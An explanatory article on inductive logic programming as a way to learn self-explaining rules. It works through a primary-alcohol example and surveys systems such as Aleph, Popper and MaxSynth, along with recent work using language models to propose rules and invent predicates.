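# Learning logic rules that explain a model's decisions: inductive logic programming and self-explaining models

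## What does it mean for a model to explain itself with logic rules?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns if-then rules from examples. The user supplies cases that belong to some class, cases that do not, and facts about them, and the program looks for rules that separate the two groups. The result is a short text in formal logic, whereas training a neural network produces a large array of numbers. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes an early application to drug design, in which an ILP system compared pairs of drugs and produced a rule for when one is more active than the other, based on the flexibility and polarisability of the chemical groups attached to each.

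If a drug or molecule gets its label because a rule applied to it, the reason for the label is that rule and the facts that made it apply. This is a self-explanation because it uses the same rules that produced the prediction. Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024) write in *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* that interpretable models "(mostly) explain themselves". The "mostly" is important because a model written in readable notation can still be hard to read. Researchers also use rules to describe models that do not run on rules, but those rules explain in a different sense, since they did not produce the predictions.

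### Facts, rules and entailment

Take the chemical class of primary alcohols. Methanol and ethanol belong to it. Propan-2-ol, better known as rubbing alcohol, is an alcohol of another kind, and dimethyl ether is no alcohol at all. Flügel and Mossakowski (2026), in *HyDI*, learn rules for classes like this one from ChEBI, a large catalogue of chemicals that matter in biology. They write each molecule down as a list of facts. With plainer names than theirs, part of the list for methanol looks like this:

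```
has_atom(methanol, m1).     has_atom(methanol, m2).
carbon(m1).                 oxygen(m2).
has_at_least_2_hs(m1).      has_1_hs(m2).
has_bond_to(m1, m2).        has_bond_to(m2, m1).
```

Here `m1` is methanol's carbon atom and `m2` is its oxygen atom. Words such as `carbon` and `has_bond_to` are predicates, which name properties or relations. Hydrogen atoms have no names and appear only as counts on the heavier atoms. ILP systems usually treat anything they cannot derive as false, so the list can omit the fact that `m1` is not a nitrogen atom.

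A rule for the class could be:

```
primary_alcohol(M) :- has_atom(M, X), carbon(X), has_at_least_2_hs(X),
                      has_bond_to(X, Y), oxygen(Y), has_1_hs(Y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The part before the sign is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. M, X and Y are variables that stand for any molecule or atom. The rule means that M is a primary alcohol if it contains a carbon that has at least two hydrogens and is bonded to an oxygen with one hydrogen.

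When M is methanol, X is `m1` and Y is `m2`, every condition in the body is on the list of facts. The facts and the rule together therefore entail `primary_alcohol(methanol)`, which means that if they are all true, it must be true too.

### The learning task

In ILP the rule is the missing piece. The learner receives background knowledge B (here, the facts about atoms and bonds), a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. Its task is to find a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

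- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻,

where ⊨ stands for "entails". So the background and the rules together must yield every positive example and no negative one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, list a further condition: B must not entail the positives by itself, since otherwise there is nothing to learn.

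With methanol and ethanol as positives and the other two molecules as negatives, the rule above passes. One can check this by hand.

- Methanol, CH₃–OH: the only carbon has three hydrogens and shares a bond with an oxygen that has one. The rule applies.
- Ethanol, CH₃–CH₂–OH: with the CH₃ carbon as X the rule fails, because that carbon's only neighbour on the list is another carbon. With the CH₂ carbon as X it succeeds, and one success is enough.
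- Propan-2-ol, CH₃–CH(OH)–CH₃: the middle carbon has a bond to the oxygen but only one hydrogen. The end carbons have three hydrogens each but no bond to the oxygen. The rule does not apply.
- Dimethyl ether, CH₃–O–CH₃: both carbons have three hydrogens and a bond to the oxygen, but the oxygen has no hydrogen. The rule does not apply.

Without the condition that the carbon has at least two hydrogens, the rule would also cover propan-2-ol, and without the condition that the oxygen has a hydrogen, it would cover dimethyl ether. Flügel and Mossakowski deliberately choose near misses as negatives, taking them first from the next broader class for each class. Propan-2-ol is their own example of a negative for primary alcohol.

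The four molecules do not, however, require the condition `carbon(X)`. No atom other than carbon has two hydrogens in any of them, so a shorter rule without that condition separates them just as well. But that rule would also count hydroxylamine, H₂N–OH, as a primary alcohol, although it contains no carbon. A hypothesis could also list methanol and ethanol by name, which would satisfy the definition but predict nothing about a new molecule. Muggleton (1991) pointed out in *Inductive Logic Programming* that infinitely many hypotheses may fit the same observations, so choosing among them requires a criterion beyond logic, such as how far a hypothesis compresses the data.

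Real data also contain errors, so there may be no sensible hypothesis that meets both conditions. Most systems relax them and look for rules that cover many positives and few negatives. By default, the ILP system Aleph scores rules by the number of positives they cover minus the number of negatives they cover. Flügel and Mossakowski's learner minimises the size of the rules plus the number of mistakes on the training examples, a criterion called minimum description length (MDL).

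The idea predates the name "inductive logic programming". Gordon Plotkin's thesis from the early 1970s, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, required a hypothesis to be simple and to explain experience, and gave a way to compute the most specific rule that generalises two given rules. Plotkin also proved that, with background knowledge, a finite rule of this kind does not always exist. According to Muggleton, this result led Ehud Shapiro to search in the opposite direction, from general rules to specific ones. Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) presented a working system in the logic programming language Prolog. Muggleton's 1991 paper placed the new field at the intersection of logic programming and machine learning. The definition of the task has changed little since, and *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) states it in nearly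 the same symbols.

### What a table leaves out

Most machine learning methods start from a table with one row per case and one column per feature. Muggleton complained in 1991 that such learners cannot express relations, which makes them unsuitable for problems such as protein folding, and that they use no background knowledge beyond a fixed set of attributes.

The alcohols show the trouble with relations on a small scale. Ethanol and dimethyl ether have the same formula, C₂H₆O. A table of atom counts gives them identical rows with opposite labels, and no learner can tell identical rows apart. Finer columns help, up to a point:

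| Molecule | Has a carbon with at least two hydrogens | Has an oxygen with one hydrogen | Those two atoms share a bond | Primary alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ethanol | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Propan-2-ol | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dimethyl ether | yes | no | no | no |

Propan-2-ol and methanol have the same values for the first two features. They differ in whether the right carbon is bonded to the right oxygen, which the rule captures by using the same X and the same Y in several conditions. A table can hold that information only if someone adds a column for the bond beforehand, which requires more or less knowing the rule already.

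Putting a whole molecule in one row, with separate columns for each atom, would take an indefinite number of columns. *Scaling Up Inductive Logic Programming by Learning From Interpretations* (Blockeel, De Raedt and colleagues, 2000) makes this point about a chemical database with separate tables for molecules, atoms and bonds. People still flatten such data into one table by summarising it. According to *Transformers Meet Relational Databases* (2024), industry has long preferred this method and the resulting models typically perform very well, but the summary necessarily loses information.

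A graph neural network can also solve this problem, since it takes atoms and bonds as input, and Flügel and Mossakowski use one for the broader chemical classes. A logic rule has the advantage of stating the relation in a form that people can read and dispute.

### Where the rules come from

Rules can relate to the model they explain in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the rules may look the same in each.

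In ordinary ILP the rules are the model, so without the rule for primary alcohols there would be no prediction. An explanation is then meant to give the actual reason for the output. Flügel and Mossakowski's system works this way for 314 of its 825 most specific classes, where a learned rule replaces the neural network. They contrast this with using ILP to explain a network's predictions afterwards, and accept that their rules reveal nothing about the network's inner workings. The rules also explain only the last step of a classification, because the network still decides whether a molecule belongs to the broader class. For example, the explanation for one molecule in the class of pyrazoles marks its membership of the broader class, the diazoles, as "not verified".

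Other researchers train a neural network first and then extract rules from its internal structure. The network may still make the predictions, and the rules are meant to be a correct translation of it. In *NN2Rules* (2022), the full list of rules is a complete decomposition of the network, so the two always agree. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, objected that researchers often claim without justification that extracted rules "explain" a model, and judge the rules by inspecting them. A proper check tests both soundness (the rules derive only what the model predicts) and completeness (they derive everything it predicts).

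A researcher can also learn rules without examining the model's internals, by feeding it inputs, recording its outputs, and treating those outputs as the true labels. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) uses the traditional name for this, the "pedagogical" approach, and contrasts it with the "decompositional" approach, which works through a network unit by unit. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses ILP to imitate agents that have learned by trial and error. The hypothesis it finds is a symbolic version of the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions. Such rules are a surrogate, a readable model trained to imitate another, and they give a post-hoc explanation, one built afterwards for a model that works in some other way.

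The usual test of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which it agrees with the original model. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that matching predictions do not guarantee that the surrogate reaches them in the same way as the original.

Suppose a network takes molecules as SMILES strings, a notation that writes methanol as CO, ethanol as CCO, propan-2-ol as CC(C)O and dimethyl ether as COC. Suppose also that it has learned to answer "primary alcohol" exactly when the string ends in CO. The rule about carbons and hydrogens agrees with this network on all four molecules, a fidelity of 100%. But the network doesn't count hydrogens, and it would reject OCC, an equally valid string for ethanol. Someone who used the rule to explain the network would not expect that error.

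### Four questions to keep apart

Rules are faithful if they match the model they are supposed to explain. Atzmueller and colleagues call faithfulness the most important requirement on an explanation, and observe that interpretable models meet it inherently, while explanations computed afterwards may not. If the rules are themselves the model, there is no separate model for them to describe incorrectly.

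Accuracy measures how well predictions match the world, and an explanation can be perfectly faithful to an inaccurate model. One rule that Flügel and Mossakowski report, for a class of steroids, found every member of the class in the test data, but 40% of the molecules it picked out did not belong. The rule left out the spatial arrangement that defines the class. It explains its wrong answers exactly as well as it explains its right ones. The full rule list of *NN2Rules* likewise has the same accuracy as the network it explains and makes the same mistakes.

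Another consideration is generalisation, meaning how well the rules work on cases outside the training examples. The rule for primary alcohols gave four correct answers out of four, but it wrongly accepts methanediol, HO–CH₂–OH, because the molecule's carbon has two hydrogens and a bond to an oxygen with one hydrogen. ChEBI's definition, as reproduced in the *primary alcohol* entry of the zebrafish database ZFIN, requires an OH group on a saturated carbon that has either three hydrogens, or two hydrogens and one other carbon attached. Methanediol falls outside this definition because its carbon has no carbon neighbour.

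Whether a rule is comprehensible depends on the people reading it. Cropper and Dumančić hold that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. But Flügel and Mossakowski found that learned rules are "not automatically understandable for domain experts", and wrote a program to translate them into English sentences and highlight the relevant atoms in a drawing of the molecule. Atzmueller and colleagues note that a model in a readable notation can also be hard to understand for other reasons, such as when a decision tree has hundreds of branches or a very short model uses features with meaningless names.

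Model size is a common proxy for comprehensibility because it is easy to compute, but it is a rough one, and people may even find very simple explanations less convincing than longer ones. In 1988, Donald Michie described a more demanding standard, "ultra-strong" machine learning, which requires that what the machine has learned measurably improve the performance of a person who receives it. By that standard, comprehensibility is how well people who have studied the rules can apply them to new cases, and measuring it requires an experiment with human participants.

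## How does an ILP system find its rules?

An ILP system searches for its rules. It builds candidate rules from the predicates in the background knowledge, tests them against the examples, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Testing a candidate is usually easy, and for the four molecules one can do it by hand. The search is hard because there are so many candidates, and ILP systems differ mainly in how they avoid testing most of them.

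### Counting the candidates

The rule for primary alcohols uses six predicates, and adding `has_3_hs`, for an atom with exactly three hydrogens, makes seven. With the variables M, X and Y, each of the five one-place predicates can take any of the three variables, and each of the two two-place predicates can take any of nine ordered pairs. This gives 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 33 possible conditions. There are 1,391,841 ways to choose between one and six of them for the body of a rule. A hypothesis may also contain several rules, and there are nearly a trillion possible pairs of rules.

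Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, give a general formula for the maximum. Suppose the head can use h different predicates and the body b, each with at most a arguments, and a rule can have at most v variables and m conditions. Write C(p, q) for the number of ways to choose q things out of p. Then

- the number of possible rules is R = h·vᵃ × [C(b·vᵃ, 1) + C(b·vᵃ, 2) + … + C(b·vᵃ, m)], and
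- the number of hypotheses with at most n rules is C(R, 1) + C(R, 2) + … + C(R, n).

These numbers grow very quickly. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, take eight simple predicates about lists and numbers and allow four variables and four literals per rule. (A literal is a predicate with its arguments, so the head and each condition are literals.) This gives at least 3,183,545 possible rules. Any subset of these is a hypothesis, so there are at least 2 to the power of 3,183,545 hypotheses.

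The first remedy is language bias, the user's limits on which rules the learner may consider. Suppose the user declares that M stands for a molecule and X and Y for atoms. This rules out conditions such as `carbon(M)`, leaving 16 of the 33 conditions and reducing the number of rule bodies to 14,892, about 1% of the original number. In many systems, the user writes these limits as mode declarations, which list the predicates a rule may contain, how often each may appear, and the type of each argument.

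A language bias can also exclude the right answer. If the predicate `has_1_hs` were missing, any rule of this kind that covered methanol would also cover dimethyl ether, because both contain a carbon with three hydrogens bonded to an oxygen. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing an appropriate bias a major challenge. In practice, someone who knows the subject has to choose it.

### From general to specific

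The second remedy is to put the candidates in order, so that one test can settle the fate of many. Compare these two rules:

```
C:  primary_alcohol(M) :- has_atom(M, A), oxygen(A).

D:  primary_alcohol(M) :- has_atom(M, X), carbon(X), has_bond_to(X, Y),
                          has_atom(M, Y), oxygen(Y).
```

If Y replaces A in rule C, every literal of C also appears in D. D therefore has all of C's conditions and some more, so C covers every molecule that D covers. C theta-subsumes D, which means that some substitution θ of the variables makes C a subset of D (Cθ ⊆ D). C is then a generalisation of D, and D is a specialisation of C. The ordering extends to sets of rules, where one set is more general than a second if every rule in the second is subsumed by some rule in the first. So adding a condition to a rule makes it more specific, but adding a rule to a hypothesis makes the hypothesis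 more general.

Entailment is hard to use for ordering rules, though it might look like the more natural choice, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of rules whether one entails the other. An algorithm can always decide theta-subsumption, although it may be slow in the worst case. A rule entails every rule it subsumes, but it can also entail rules it doesn't subsume. A learner that relies on subsumption therefore misses some entailments but never infers a false one.

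Two facts follow, and most ILP systems use them in some form:

- If a hypothesis covers a negative example, so does every generalisation of it.
- If a hypothesis misses a positive example, so does every specialisation of it.

Cropper and Dumančić sort search methods by how they move through this ordering. Top-down systems start with a rule that covers too much and add conditions, while bottom-up systems start with a rule that covers too little and remove conditions. Newer systems, which they call meta-level ILP, describe the whole search as a logic problem and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Other systems adjust numerical weights by gradient descent, as when training a neural network.

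### Progol and Aleph: start from one example

Progol, which Muggleton published in 1995, and the later system Aleph combine the top-down and bottom-up directions. They build a hypothesis one rule at a time:

1. Pick a positive example that no rule covers yet.
2. Build its bottom clause, the most specific rule that covers it.
3. Search the generalisations of the bottom clause for the rule with the best score.
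4. Add this rule to the hypothesis and set aside the positives it covers.
5. Repeat until no positives are left.

If the first example is methanol, the bottom clause contains everything the background knowledge holds about methanol, with variables in place of the names:

```
primary_alcohol(M) :- has_atom(M, X), carbon(X), has_at_least_2_hs(X),
                      has_3_hs(X), has_atom(M, Y), oxygen(Y), has_1_hs(Y),
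                      has_bond_to(X, Y), has_bond_to(Y, X).
```

It has nine conditions, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to keep or drop them. Using the example cuts the search from more than a million rule bodies to a few hundred, all of which cover methanol.

The search can begin with the rule that every molecule is a primary alcohol. Aleph's default score is the number of positives covered minus the number of negatives covered, so this rule scores 2 − 2 = 0. A rule requiring an atom that has three hydrogens and is bonded to an oxygen with one hydrogen scores 1, because it covers methanol but not ethanol. Changing "three hydrogens" to "at least two hydrogens" makes the rule cover both positives and no negatives, so it scores 2. No rule can score higher on these molecules, so Aleph would accept it, set aside methanol and ethanol, and stop.

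The bottom clause grows with the size of the example. Ethanol has only one more atom on its list, but its bottom clause has 14 conditions, which can be combined in 16,384 ways. Cropper and colleagues note that bottom clauses can be very large, can take a lot of computation to build, and usually contain redundant conditions. In the clause for methanol, for example, `has_at_least_2_hs(X)` is redundant because it follows from `has_3_hs(X)`.

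A more basic limitation comes from learning one rule at a time. According to Cropper and Morel, systems of this kind tend to find overly specific solutions and struggle with recursion, where a rule refers to the very predicate it defines. A recursive program for the last element of a list looks like this:

```
last(List, End) :- head(List, End), tail(List, Rest), empty(Rest).
last(List, End) :- tail(List, Rest), last(Rest, End).
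```

The first line handles lists with one element. The second handles longer lists by removing the first element and applying the definition again to the rest. The second line derives nothing on its own, so a system that scores rules one at a time cannot detect its value unless the examples also include the shorter lists.

### Metagol and ILASP

Metagol restricts the shape of the rules. The user supplies metarules, which are templates with blanks where the predicates should go. The "chain" metarule is `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`, and one way to fill it in is `last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B)`, which finds the last element of a list by reversing the list and taking the first. Metagol can also put a new name in a blank and then look for rules that define it. This is predicate invention. Two uses of the chain template, for instance, are enough to define the third element of a list:

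```
third(A, B) :- inv1(A, C), head(C, B).
inv1(A, B)  :- tail(A, C), tail(C, B).
```

The invented predicate `inv1` removes the first two elements. It was not in the background knowledge, and its name is meaningless to a reader. The main difficulty with Metagol is choosing templates, because the user has to guess the form of the answer in advance. Cropper and Morel find this especially awkward when predicates have more than two arguments.

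ILASP learns programs for answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy all the given rules and constraints. Conditions in ASP can contain "not", so the learned rules can have exceptions. For example, the rule for primary alcohols wrongly accepts methanediol, and the condition "and X does not have bonds to two different oxygens" would exclude it. Cropper and Morel describe a version called ILASP3, which first generates every rule that the language bias allows. It then finds the best set of these rules, looks for an example that the set gets wrong, turns the reason for the error into a constraint, and tries again. Users can also attach penalties to examples, so that ILASP3 may leave a doubtful one uncovered and incur its penalty.

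Listing every candidate rule in advance works only when there are few of them. *Learning Logic Programs by Combining Programs* (Cropper and Hocquette, 2022) reports that two systems that do this considered at most 1,000 and 1,267 candidate rules in their experiments. The simplest task in the paper's own experiments has 31,860 candidate rules, and one about a coin game has roughly 10¹⁵.

### Popper: learn from failed hypotheses

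Popper takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. Cropper and Morel built it around a loop that generates a hypothesis, tests it, and uses any failure to rule out others. Cropper and Hocquette later added a combining step. The loop now has four stages:

- **Generate.** An ASP solver proposes a hypothesis that satisfies the language bias and all constraints so far. It goes through the hypotheses by size, starting with the smallest.
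- **Test.** Prolog checks which positive and negative examples the hypothesis covers. If it covers at least one positive and no negatives, Popper saves it as promising.
- **Combine.** A solver looks for the smallest set of promising hypotheses that together cover all the positives.
- **Constrain.** Popper turns the test result into constraints on what the solver may propose next.

Testing smaller programs first guarantees a small result. It also helps with pruning because, as *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) points out, small programs rule out more of the search space when they fail.

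The loop could go as follows on the four molecules. Every rule below has the head `primary_alcohol(M)` and a body that begins with `has_atom(M, X)`, and its size includes these two literals.

| Remaining conditions | Size | Positives covered | Negatives covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| X has at least two hydrogens and a bond to Y; Y has at least two hydrogens | 5 | ethanol | none |
| X has three hydrogens and a bond to Y; Y is an oxygen | 5 | methanol | dimethyl ether |
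| X is a carbon with a bond to Y; Y is an oxygen with one hydrogen | 6 | both | propan-2-ol |
| X has three hydrogens and a bond to Y; Y is an oxygen with one hydrogen | 6 | methanol | none |
| X has at least two hydrogens and a bond to Y; Y is an oxygen with one hydrogen | 6 | both | none |

If Popper tests a rule that covers any molecule with a carbon bonded to an oxygen that has one hydrogen, it finds that the rule is too general because it covers propan-2-ol, a negative example. Popper then adds a generalisation constraint, which removes everything more general from the search, such as the same rule without `carbon(X)` or any hypothesis that contains this rule alongside others. More specific rules remain, including a correct one that also requires the carbon to have at least two hydrogens.

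A rule that requires an atom with three hydrogens bonded to such an oxygen is too specific, because it misses ethanol. Popper adds a specialisation constraint, which removes every version of the rule with further conditions, since none of them could cover ethanol either. But the rule covers methanol and no negative examples, so Popper saves it as promising.

The rule in the first row of the table covers ethanol, the three-hydrogen rule covers methanol, and neither covers a negative example, so the combine stage can now join them into a solution with 11 literals. This solution is poor because the first-row rule would also classify ethane, CH₃–CH₃, as a primary alcohol. Popper keeps it as the best so far and from then on accepts only hypotheses with at most 10 literals. Later the solver proposes the rule in the last row, which solves the task on its own with 6 literals. By then Popper has exhausted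 all the smaller hypotheses, so it stops, having proved that no smaller solution exists in the space it was given.

The winning rule omits `carbon(X)`, so it still classifies hydroxylamine as a primary alcohol. Popper's guarantee covers the size of the hypothesis and its fit to the training examples. Only another training example, such as hydroxylamine labelled negative, would make Popper put `carbon(X)` back.

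The two versions of Popper differ in how they treat the rule in the second row of the table, which misses a positive example and covers a negative one. The original system removed both the rule's generalisations and its specialisations, which was safe because it generated hypotheses with several rules as a whole. The newer version generates mostly single rules and joins them afterwards, so it must keep the specialisations. Here, adding the condition that the oxygen has a hydrogen turns the failed rule into the promising one for methanol. In return, the newer version has far fewer candidates to generate. With m possible rules and up to k rules per hypothesis, Cropper and Hocquette estimate about mᵏ candidates for the old version and m for the new one, leaving aside recursion and predicate invention. For the 14,892 typed rule bodies and two rules per hypothesis, that is about 222 million candidates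 for the old version and 14,892 for the new one.

### When some examples are wrong

If one of the labels is wrong, a search for a perfect hypothesis either fails or produces extra rules to fit the error. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, changed Popper's combine stage to deal with this. Their system, MaxSynth, minimises the MDL cost of a hypothesis, which *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) spells out as

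cost = program size + false positives + false negatives.

Size is the number of literals. A false positive is a negative example that the hypothesis covers, and a false negative is a positive example that it does not cover.

Suppose there are 200 labelled molecules, a few of them with wrong labels. Hypothesis A is a single rule with 6 literals that covers 3 negatives and misses 4 positives. Hypothesis B adds three rules for the difficult cases. It has 24 literals, covers 1 negative and misses no positives.

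- A costs 6 + 3 + 4 = 13.
- B costs 24 + 1 + 0 = 25.

MaxSynth would choose A, because the 18 extra literals in B correct only 6 mistakes. With ten times as many molecules and the same error rates, A's total would be 6 + 30 + 40 = 76 and B's only 24 + 10 + 0 = 34, so MaxSynth would choose B. That is reasonable, since an exception that recurs sixty times is less likely to be a labelling error.

By the same arithmetic, the correct six-literal rule scores 6 on the original four molecules. An empty hypothesis, which classifies nothing as a primary alcohol, has no literals and misses two positives, so it scores 2 and MDL prefers it. The six-literal rule would need more than six positives to beat the empty hypothesis. Exact fit and MDL can therefore disagree on small data sets, and the choice between them depends on how far one trusts the labels.

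In experiments on drug design, game playing and program synthesis, Hocquette and colleagues found that the method can be more accurate than existing methods and can handle moderate noise. Weighting one literal the same as one error is a convention. One alternative, from *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025), lets the user specify how much noise to expect.

### Removing pointless and duplicate rules

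Popper learns what to avoid from hypotheses that fail. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna showed that the background knowledge alone already excludes many rules, before the system has looked at a single training example. Their program Shrinker looks for four kinds of pointless rule, each of which has a counterpart among the four molecules:

- A rule whose conditions can never hold together, such as `carbon(X)` and `oxygen(X)`.
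- A rule in which one condition implies another, as `has_3_hs(X)` implies `has_at_least_2_hs(X)`.
- A rule that repeats a relation with only one possible answer. Each atom belongs to a single molecule, so `has_atom(M, X)` and `has_atom(N, X)` force M and N to be the same.
- A rule with a condition that is always true. Every atom in the four molecules has a bond, so `has_bond_to(X, Y)` excludes nothing if Y appears nowhere else.

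On each of 419 tasks, including visual puzzles, game rules and drug design, Shrinker ran for ten seconds and then Popper ran for up to an hour. Learning became faster on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and slower on 18, by about a second. More than half the tasks showed no significant difference. Most of the benefit came from conditions that imply one another. The most extreme speedups came in separate runs with a 24-hour limit, where one game task went from 6.5 hours to 1 second and another from 10 hours to 33 seconds.

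Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna also prove that Shrinker never removes an optimal hypothesis. In practice, accuracy fell on 24 tasks and rose on 15, and they attribute the losses mainly to Popper's ban on using the same variable twice in one literal. The proof also covers only optimality on the training data. In the background facts about the four molecules, every atom with at least two hydrogens is a carbon, so Shrinker would treat `carbon(X)` as redundant next to `has_at_least_2_hs(X)` and exclude the textbook rule for primary alcohols from the start. A larger collection of molecules that included some nitrogen compounds would prevent this.

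Many of the remaining candidates are the same rule with different variable names. Swapping X and Y throughout a rule doesn't change its meaning, but the solver treats the result as a new candidate. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, prove that recognising all such duplicates is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem with no known fast general algorithm. They instead use a faster test that catches many of the duplicates. It puts the variables in alphabetical order and rejects a rule if a condition skips a variable that no earlier condition has introduced. A rule that begins with `has_atom(M, X), has_bond_to(X, Y)` passes. The equivalent version with `has_atom(M, Y), has_bond_to(Y, X)` skips X in the first condition, so the solver never proposes it.

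With this test, Popper learned faster on 128 of 449 tasks and more slowly on 12. The effect is clearest when rules may have many variables. On one task about classifying trains, generating candidates without the test took 125 seconds with seven variables and 1,411 seconds with eight, and it reached the one-hour limit with nine. With the test, it took 4, 7 and 17 seconds.

### Language models as rule proposers

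All the systems described so far treat predicates as arbitrary symbols. Popper would work the same way if `carbon` and `oxygen` were named `p1` and `p2`. A person who saw the words "primary alcohol" would probably write a good rule at the first attempt, and a large language model might too. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the ASP solver in Popper's generate stage with a language model and keeps Prolog as the checker.

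The model receives the background knowledge, all the examples, and a list of the predicates it may use, and proposes three candidates. Prolog tests each of them. If none is correct, the model gets a report on whether the best one was too general or too specific, with some of the examples it got wrong. When a rule covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI locks it and prompts the model for rules that cover the remaining positives, much as Aleph does. The process can take up to 20 rounds. The model then tries to shorten the result, and Prolog tests the shorter versions too.

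Benterki and colleagues compared three models with Popper on 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark collection. They then repeated the test after replacing the predicate names with meaningless ones such as `p1`, which does not affect Popper.

| System | Tasks solved | Mean rounds | Mean rounds with names hidden | Mean seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 of 30 | 6.8 | not tested | 82 |
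| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 |

The models usually needed only one or two attempts, but they were still much slower than Popper overall because each call to a language model takes far longer than a step of the solver. There were exceptions. For example, one visual puzzle took Popper 1,186 seconds and ten refinements, while all three models solved it in one or two rounds.

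When the names were hidden, all three models still solved every task, so they did not depend on the meaning of words like "parent" or "score". But they needed more rounds. On the hardest task, from the puzzle game Zendo, the number rose from 1–7 to 11–17. This test cannot show whether the models had seen these public tasks in training, because changing the names leaves each task's structure the same. Benterki and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining may have given the models an advantage, and that the perfect score is partly due to using only Popper's benchmarks.

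The two kinds of system also searched different spaces. Popper had limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules, and ALBI did not. The models used features of Prolog that were not on the list of allowed predicates. In the Zendo task, one model used an inequality sign to say that two pieces differed and finished in 4 rounds, whereas Popper, which had no such sign, took 26. A user may prefer the shorter rule, but it shows that the language bias no longer restricts the learner.

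Earlier results were weaker. Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, in *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, also gave language models feedback from a formal inference engine, and graded the tasks by how the rules depend on one another. According to Benterki and colleagues, the models in that study came close to ILP systems on simple theories but struggled with long chains of predicates. Better models surely explain part of the difference, but they still often fail at harder tasks. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, asked language models to find a single logical formula that picks out the labelled objects in several small artificial worlds. The formulas can contain nested statements such as "for every object there is another such that…", and one misclassified object counts as failure.

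Batzoglou's system checks each proposed formula exactly and then repairs it. If the formula covers too much, the system adds a condition with "and", and if it covers too little, the system adds an alternative with "or". It then returns the best formula so far to the model, along with the errors that formula still makes. Over at most six rounds, the average success rate rose from 4.7% to 29.0% on a broad set of problems, and from 29.9% to 59.4% on a deliberately difficult set with a different group of models, several of them newer. The system did better than asking the same model repeatedly without feedback in all nine direct comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points. Even with exact checking, average success rates on these problems remained well below ALBI's perfect score.

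In all these systems, the language model only helps to write the rules. Prolog or another exact procedure then applies them, so the chain of rules and facts behind a prediction is still a self-explanation, whether the rules first came from a solver or a language model.

### Language models that invent predicates

Sometimes an ILP system cannot find the right rule because its background knowledge lacks a useful concept. Language models can help with this too. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* uses them to set up the language bias. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use language models to invent new predicates and Aleph, which cannot invent predicates, to learn the rules.

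Their tasks are nine types of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush. To keep the models from simply recalling the rules of poker, Yu and colleagues presented each hand as a train, with the cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers. When they asked a model what the data described, it took them for a well-known puzzle about trains. In poker terms, a typical invention was

```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :- exist_card(Hand, C1), exist_card(Hand, C2),
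                            C1 \= C2, rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R).
```

where `\=` means "is not the same as". With this predicate available, Aleph needs only one short rule, `one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand)`.

ADVENT also alternates between proposing definitions and checking them. In one run on this task, the model's first definition was that positive hands contain two cards of the same suit. Prolog ran this definition on sample hands and found that it was also true of negative hands. The model then queried the suits and ranks of all the cards, which revealed the repeated rank.

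Yu and colleagues tested seven language models in 45 trials each and counted a trial as successful only if the system ended with the correct rule. Aleph alone learned none of the nine concepts. It learned six when each card had a fixed position in the hand, but the results were clumsy. For example, it needed ten rules for "one pair", one for each pair of positions. When a language model supplied the predicates and nothing checked them, the success rate was 58%. It was 73% when the model criticised its own proposals and 80% when Prolog checked them. For one model, self-criticism lowered the rate from 62% to 49%.

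The system also stores the predicates it invents for use in later tasks. Its success rate was 80% with this store and 67% without it. The store helped most with hands that combine simpler ones, such as the straight flush, where the success rate was 31 points higher with it. On the plain flush, which needs only one shared suit, the success rate was 9 points lower with the store, perhaps because the older predicates were a distraction.

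These numbers are less impressive than they first appear. Aleph failed at one pair because it could not state that two cards are different, but a user could have supplied that inequality by hand. Also, the negative examples came from weaker hands, and the rule for one pair is correct only when compared with those. It would accept a full house, which also contains two cards of the same rank.

The remaining advantage is that the invented predicates have readable names. The model can also use a name like `has_duplicate_rank` to judge whether an old predicate might be useful for a new task, which it could not do with `inv1`. Experiments with people are needed to determine whether invented predicates help human readers.

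### What an exhaustive search can prove

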